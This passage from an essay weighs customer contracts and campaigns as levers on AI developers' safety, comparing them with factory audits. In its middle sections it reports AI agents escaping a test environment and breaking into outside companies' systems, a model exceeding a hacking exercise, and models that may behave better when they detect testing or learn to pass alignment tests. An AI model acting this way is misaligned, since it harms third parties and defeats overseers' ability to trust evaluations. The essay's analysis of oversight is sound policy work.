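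Customers have therefore shown that they can bargain with AI developers, but apart from the boycott there is little sign that they have done so on the public's behalf. Clothing brands such as Nike didn't start bargaining on workers' behalf unprompted either.

### Proposals for corporate campaigns on AI

Jamie Harris, who has studied the histories of several social movements, argued in 2023 that people worried about AI should learn from campaigns against companies. Harris's main example was animal welfare, where advocates had won some 3,000 new corporate policies over about ten years, many of them promises to stop using eggs from caged hens. Almost 1,000 companies, or 88% of those whose deadlines had passed, had kept their cage-free promises. That is a much better record than most codes of conduct have, though a company can check whether its eggs come from caged hens more easily than whether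 a factory forged its time sheets.

Harris also pointed to activists who had disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections in the United States, and to pressure on Starbucks that probably hastened its use of Fair Trade coffee. In these movements, some groups negotiated politely with companies while others threatened them with bad publicity. AI had plenty of expert researchers and a few small protest groups, but almost nobody in between. Harris wanted a non-profit with full-time staff that would ask individual companies for specific changes, first in meetings and then, if they refused, through public criticism.

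A campaigner who had recently left The Humane League, an animal-welfare group, raised a serious doubt in reply. A company gives in if it expects the campaign to cost it more than conceding would. Switching to cage-free eggs makes one ingredient somewhat more expensive for a food company, so a moderately sized campaign could make refusing cost more than switching. An AI developer that slows down to make its models safer might lose the lead in an enormously valuable market, and a campaign could not easily threaten a loss that large. Economists use a similar inequality for factories, with the expected penalty in place of the campaign's cost.

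OpenAI's response to QuitGPT fits the argument. If all 700,000 people who had pledged by June to cancel ChatGPT had been paying $20 a month for the standard subscription, and all had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. The real loss must have been much smaller, because many of them were probably using the free version. OpenAI kept its Pentagon deal, which was worth up to $200 million, and changed the surveillance wording. The Pentagon was willing to accept the change, and it cost OpenAI very little.

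Harris answered that fierce competition could also help campaigners. If a delay of a few months hurts an AI developer so much, a campaign that threatens to cause one has strong leverage. The doubter came to agree that this was possible. Campaigners would need to find a lawful way to delay a developer, and the loss of some subscribers would not cause a delay.

The second problem raised in the same exchange was what to ask for. A campaign on eggs can name an existing standard, but in 2023 there was no agreed set of AI safety tests, and a company can promise to "take safety seriously" without changing anything. The doubter suggested that a trusted outside body should approve the tests. A developer could then promise, even before the details existed, to run whatever tests that body approved and publish the results.

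The doubter later founded the Midas Project, an American non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to adopt safety policies and tracks whether they keep their promises. An early target sold an AI coding agent mostly to businesses, and one critic questioned whether public pressure could influence such a company. The reply was that animal-welfare groups had done well against catering firms, which also sell to institutions. A catering firm can lose a contract worth millions if one university or hospital objects to how its suppliers treat animals, just as Russell Athletic lost its university licences. The critic accepted this, but thought AI companies would worry more about losing employees than about their public image.

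Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made a broader proposal on 9 September 2026. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) calls for a public boycott on the grounds that AI developers admit their work is dangerous and have no serious plan to control it. Marcus worries about catastrophes such as AI-designed diseases and attacks on critical infrastructure, though he doubts that AI will wipe out humanity. He thinks current models are too unreliable to trust with so much power. He calls a boycott a "last but possibly necessary resort", after several years in which the US Senate had put nothing substantial to a vote.

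Marcus would end the boycott once the developers "get their house in order", which means AI that follows instructions reliably. The essay argues that this may require designs other than today's large language models. Meeting that demand would cost developers far more than adding a clause to a contract, so by the doubter's reasoning the boycott would have to be far larger than QuitGPT to succeed. It would also be harder to join, because QuitGPT's supporters could move to Claude or Gemini, while people joining this boycott would have to give up all such tools. And a developer that improved its models when its rivals did not would have no guarantee that customers would return. Harris found, in the history of American anti-abortion campaigns, that boycotting everything one company sold seemed more promising than boycotting one type of product from every company.

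## How far the factory record applies to AI developers

A campaign aimed at AI customers needs a demand specific enough for somebody to notice when a developer breaks it. The following clause is an invented illustration, and no customer is known to have signed anything like it. Suppose a group of banks, hospitals and public bodies put it into their contracts with every AI developer they buy from:

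1. The developer publishes an account of every serious incident within 30 days of discovering it. An incident is serious if a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, or if a safeguard against weapons-making fails. It counts even if it happens during testing and nobody is hurt.
2. Before the developer releases a model, testers chosen by the customers get four weeks to examine it and then publish their findings. The developer may remove trade secrets, but the testers may say that it has done so.
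3. An outside body named in the contract can take the developer to arbitration over either duty.

The clause's reporting deadline makes it easier to enforce than a promise of "responsible AI". Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges between its models and roughly 50,000 contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and the logging that would have alerted reviewers. Anthropic later searched the exchanges and flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of them from its own teams or from deliberate tests. It disclosed the failure on 14 August 2026. If it discovered the problem in April, the clause would have required an account by the end of May. Under a promise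 of responsible AI, critics could call the eleven months irresponsible, Anthropic could reply that it had fixed and disclosed the fault, and an arbitrator would have no way to choose between them.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that California's law did not require OpenAI to report this, because it covers only incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation.

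### Bargaining power

A few clothing brands bought from thousands of factories that could make much the same clothes, whereas in AI many customers buy from a few developers. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which 35% to 67% of businesses said they had built AI into their operations, and warn that this growth may concentrate market power in the few companies whose models others build on. They add that a customer may be unable to undo a change the developer makes. If an update makes a hospital's transcription app worse, the hospital may have to find another developer.

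Foxconn is more like an AI developer than a T-shirt factory is, because Apple could not easily replace it. Foxconn missed its deadline for meeting the legal limit on working hours. Most AI customers have less leverage than Apple had, since Apple bought phones by the million, while losing one bank as a customer would hardly affect a developer.

But AI customers can switch faster than Apple could. The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models in roughly six months. A customer can therefore credibly threaten to leave any one developer, but not all of them. If every developer refuses the clause, customers have to drop it or stop using advanced AI. If one leading developer signed, customers could switch to it instead.

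Customers can also act together, as about a hundred universities did against Russell Athletic. Suppose 100 customers each spend $10 million a year with one developer at a 30% profit margin, giving it $300 million a year in profit. If the developer's next model will add $1 billion a year to its profits, a four-week delay for testing would cost about $77 million. The developer should accept the delay if it thinks there is more than about a one in four chance that the customers will otherwise leave for a year. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that a rival launches first and keeps the market, which could lose the developer much more than $300 million. Customers could reduce the problem by letting their testers work alongside the developer's safety team before launch, which might add no delay.

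Publishing incidents embarrasses AI developers but is otherwise less of a burden, so customers have a better chance of making it a duty. For the same reason, campaigners got Nike to disclose its factory addresses before they won anything on wages.

Campaigners also may not need the customers, since OpenAI is already well known and QuitGPT put pressure on it directly. But customers can add pressure through a contract, which lasts after the publicity has faded.

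### Checking a model

Two engineers checking whether a gate across a fire exit locks would almost certainly agree. Nobody has an equivalent test for alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the aims its developer intended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on them. Cotra, who worked on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify and wants outsiders to produce new evidence instead.

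Some dangerous behaviour is common enough for a short test to catch. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester would have about a 90% chance of seeing the problem within ten runs. But if a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a tester who makes 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. Customers who run the same model a million times a day will encounter the problem about 100 times a day.

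A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, much as a factory manager can unlock the exits on the morning of an audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

The best evidence on how outsiders check AI developers' claims comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In May 2026 it examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, which relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence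 of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The rating would therefore need another review once models become more capable.

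How much outsiders could see, and how much they could tell the public, varied a good deal within three months:

| METR's work in 2026 | What the examiners could see | What the developer could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, August | Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved | Any non-public information |
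| Anthropic's misalignment assessment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing |
| Anthropic's use of AI in research, 5 November | The internal report and extensive other non-public data | Non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November work had the best access and the heaviest redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it removed details that could help its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but, in a conclusion unwelcome to Anthropic, finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's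 own early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust, although METR can publish a disagreement with the company, which few factory auditors can do.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what it is checking. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied their access to a model's internal workings, the number of questions they could ask and their computing power. When the task was to estimate how differently a system treated two groups of people, more questions and more computing power helped most. To catch a developer substituting a false answer for the model's real one, the auditor needed internal access. In a test on four large language models, some initial access to the internal workings mattered most for detecting lies, but deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were new to the auditor. The first two tasks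 used small, simple models, so those results may not apply to the largest ones. Still, the findings suggest that the testers in the clause would need more access than an ordinary customer account gives, though perhaps less than full access, so the two sides could negotiate over how much to allow.

Past incidents are easier to investigate at an AI developer than in a factory, because an exchange with a model usually leaves a record, while a door that a manager locks at noon and unlocks at six leaves none. When Anthropic looked for cases of its models breaking into outside systems, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, it found another set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment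 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The fourth incident happened in January and was discovered in August. The clause's 30 days run from discovery, so Anthropic would have had no duty to publish the incident during those seven months. A developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to publish, so customers would also need to require regular searches that the testers can check.

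### Who chooses the testers

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits in fields from finance to nursing homes to see how outside checks on AI might work. The audit systems differed in five main ways: what the auditors examine, how independent they are, what access and legal protection they get, what standards they work to, and what happens to the results. Every system gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outsiders examining AI mostly lacked in 2022. The paper compares auditing a big technology platform to auditing human rights in a large supply chain, and warns of the same weaknesses, such as companies picking and paying their own auditors and findings staying secret.

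Developers have since become somewhat more open to outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a METR team and refers to a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

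Its other main partner, the consulting firm Accenture, fits that principle less well, because it helps businesses adopt AI and so gains when they trust it. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Factory auditors recorded slightly fewer violations when the supplier paid them, and the effect could be larger when auditors have to judge whether evidence is convincing instead of counting items such as fire extinguishers.

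Having customers choose the testers removes only part of the conflict of interest. A bank that has spent a year building its services around a model does not want to hear that the model is unsafe, and clothing brands had the same reason to prefer clean reports on their suppliers.

Funding is another difficulty. The Bangladesh Accord ran on about $11 million a year, which 100 AI customers could match by paying $110,000 each. Anthropic and Accenture's plans total at least $400 million a year. Testers funded only by customers would have a small fraction of that, and might struggle to hire people who understand the models well enough to find problems.

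### Who could enforce the clause

Under the Accord, the same people knew about the danger, would have died from it, and had a union that could bring a case.

In AI those roles belong to different people. A developer's employees know the most about what happens inside, but Cotra points out that they gain more than outsiders do from moving fast. They may also be afraid to speak. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models. The public might suffer from a catastrophe but is outside the company. Customers have a contract with the developer but may lose nothing when a model breaks into somebody else's computers.

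METR has expertise and now has people inside Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still cannot hold the company to account, because it has too few staff, close social ties to developers, and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Contracts with customers would address the lack of authority, but not the shortage of staff or the social ties. If a developer had promised 100 customers that it would admit certain testers, it could not send the testers away without breaking 100 contracts.

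The best candidate is probably a new body, funded by the customers, with some board members from outside the industry and a secure way for developers' employees to report problems. The Worker Rights Consortium gave universities a similar body in 2000. The contracts would have to give the new body its own right to bring a case, so that it did not have to rely on a customer, such as a bank, to sue its supplier.

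An arbitrator could easily enforce the publication duty by ordering the developer to publish. A fixed payment could discourage delay. At 5% of the customers' yearly spending, it would be $50 million on $1 billion of contracts. By the compliance inequality, if the developer thought it had an even chance of being caught, this payment would deter it from hiding an incident only if hiding it was worth less than $50 million. With a one in ten chance of being caught, that threshold falls to about $5.6 million, and bad news before a big contract or a share sale could easily cost the developer more.

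A breach is harder to remedy when a developer releases a model without giving the testers access. The arbitrator could order late testing, or order the developer to suspend a model that runs on its own servers. But suspension would also cut off hospitals and banks that relied on the model, and it would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The Accord gave factory owners time to make repairs, but had buildings evacuated if they might collapse. An AI agreement would similarly need the power to delay a release, and developers racing their competitors would be most reluctant to grant that power.

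An arbitrator could not enforce a promise of responsible AI, because it requires no specific action. Developers also revise their own voluntary rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which the campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show the risk was under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be a fair reason when the science is moving fast, but an obligation that a company can rewrite alone is closer to a code of conduct than to the Accord.

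### If the disaster comes first

Brands signed the Accord only after the Rana Plaza collapse. If AI customers also wait for a catastrophe before they act, and that catastrophe is an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control, an agreement signed afterwards would come too late to serve most of its purpose.

There is some reason to hope that smaller shocks will be enough. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026, although nobody had died and no customer campaign had forced them to. But after a run of incidents that do little harm, people can also come to expect little harm from the next one. Either way, the Accord's text was nearly ready before Rana Plaza collapsed, so campaigners lose nothing by drafting a clause and finding a few willing customers before the next incident.

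Inspection also has to come earlier for AI models than it did for factories. Factory owners had months or years after an inspection to make repairs, and many used all of that time. In October and November, METR published its verdicts on the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. Four weeks of testing before release would be much quicker, but the testers would lack the evidence from months of public use that helped persuade METR in May.

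The clause also takes effect too late to address some dangers. Developers use new models internally before selling them, and Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Its risk report rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models as less likely to come from customers' use than from Anthropic's own use. A duty tied to release would never apply to Model 2. Customers could instead demand testing before internal use, but then they would be setting terms for something they were not buying. This would be particularly difficult for European public bodies, because procurement law there requires contract conditions to relate to the purchase.

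### If customers go elsewhere

Clothing brands could avoid costly standards by moving their orders abroad, and AI work can move without anyone building a factory. The Pentagon has already switched to developers that accept its terms, and any customer that thinks a tested model arrives too late or is too restrictive can also switch.

Losing customers also has different consequences in the two industries. When a brand leaves a safe factory, workers lose their jobs, but a building's dangers affect only the people in or near it. If customers leave a careful AI developer for a careless one, the careless one has more money to build stronger models, which puts even people who bought nothing from either at greater risk. This is the best argument against pressuring only the most responsive company. Amodei makes a related argument for Anthropic's strategy when he says that a careful developer can raise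 standards across the industry much more effectively if its models are among the best. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to stay in front, and without a limit it would justify almost any compromise, but it is reasonable to think that rivals pay more attention to a leader.

A developer that searched 481 million transcripts and published the incidents it found could look more dangerous than a rival that had not searched, just as better reporting probably raised the injury count in Boudreau's experiment. Customers would need to treat the rival's silence as a warning, which is easier if the rival has signed the same clause.

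A clause in customers' contracts has an advantage over a promise by one developer, because the customers can demand it of all their suppliers and developers that refuse lose the orders. Developers that accept the clause could still lose customers outside the group to a cheaper or less cautious model, so the group would have to include enough of the market for refusing to hurt a developer. Rival developers accepted common scrutiny at least once, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Participation was voluntary, and any of the four could decline next time.
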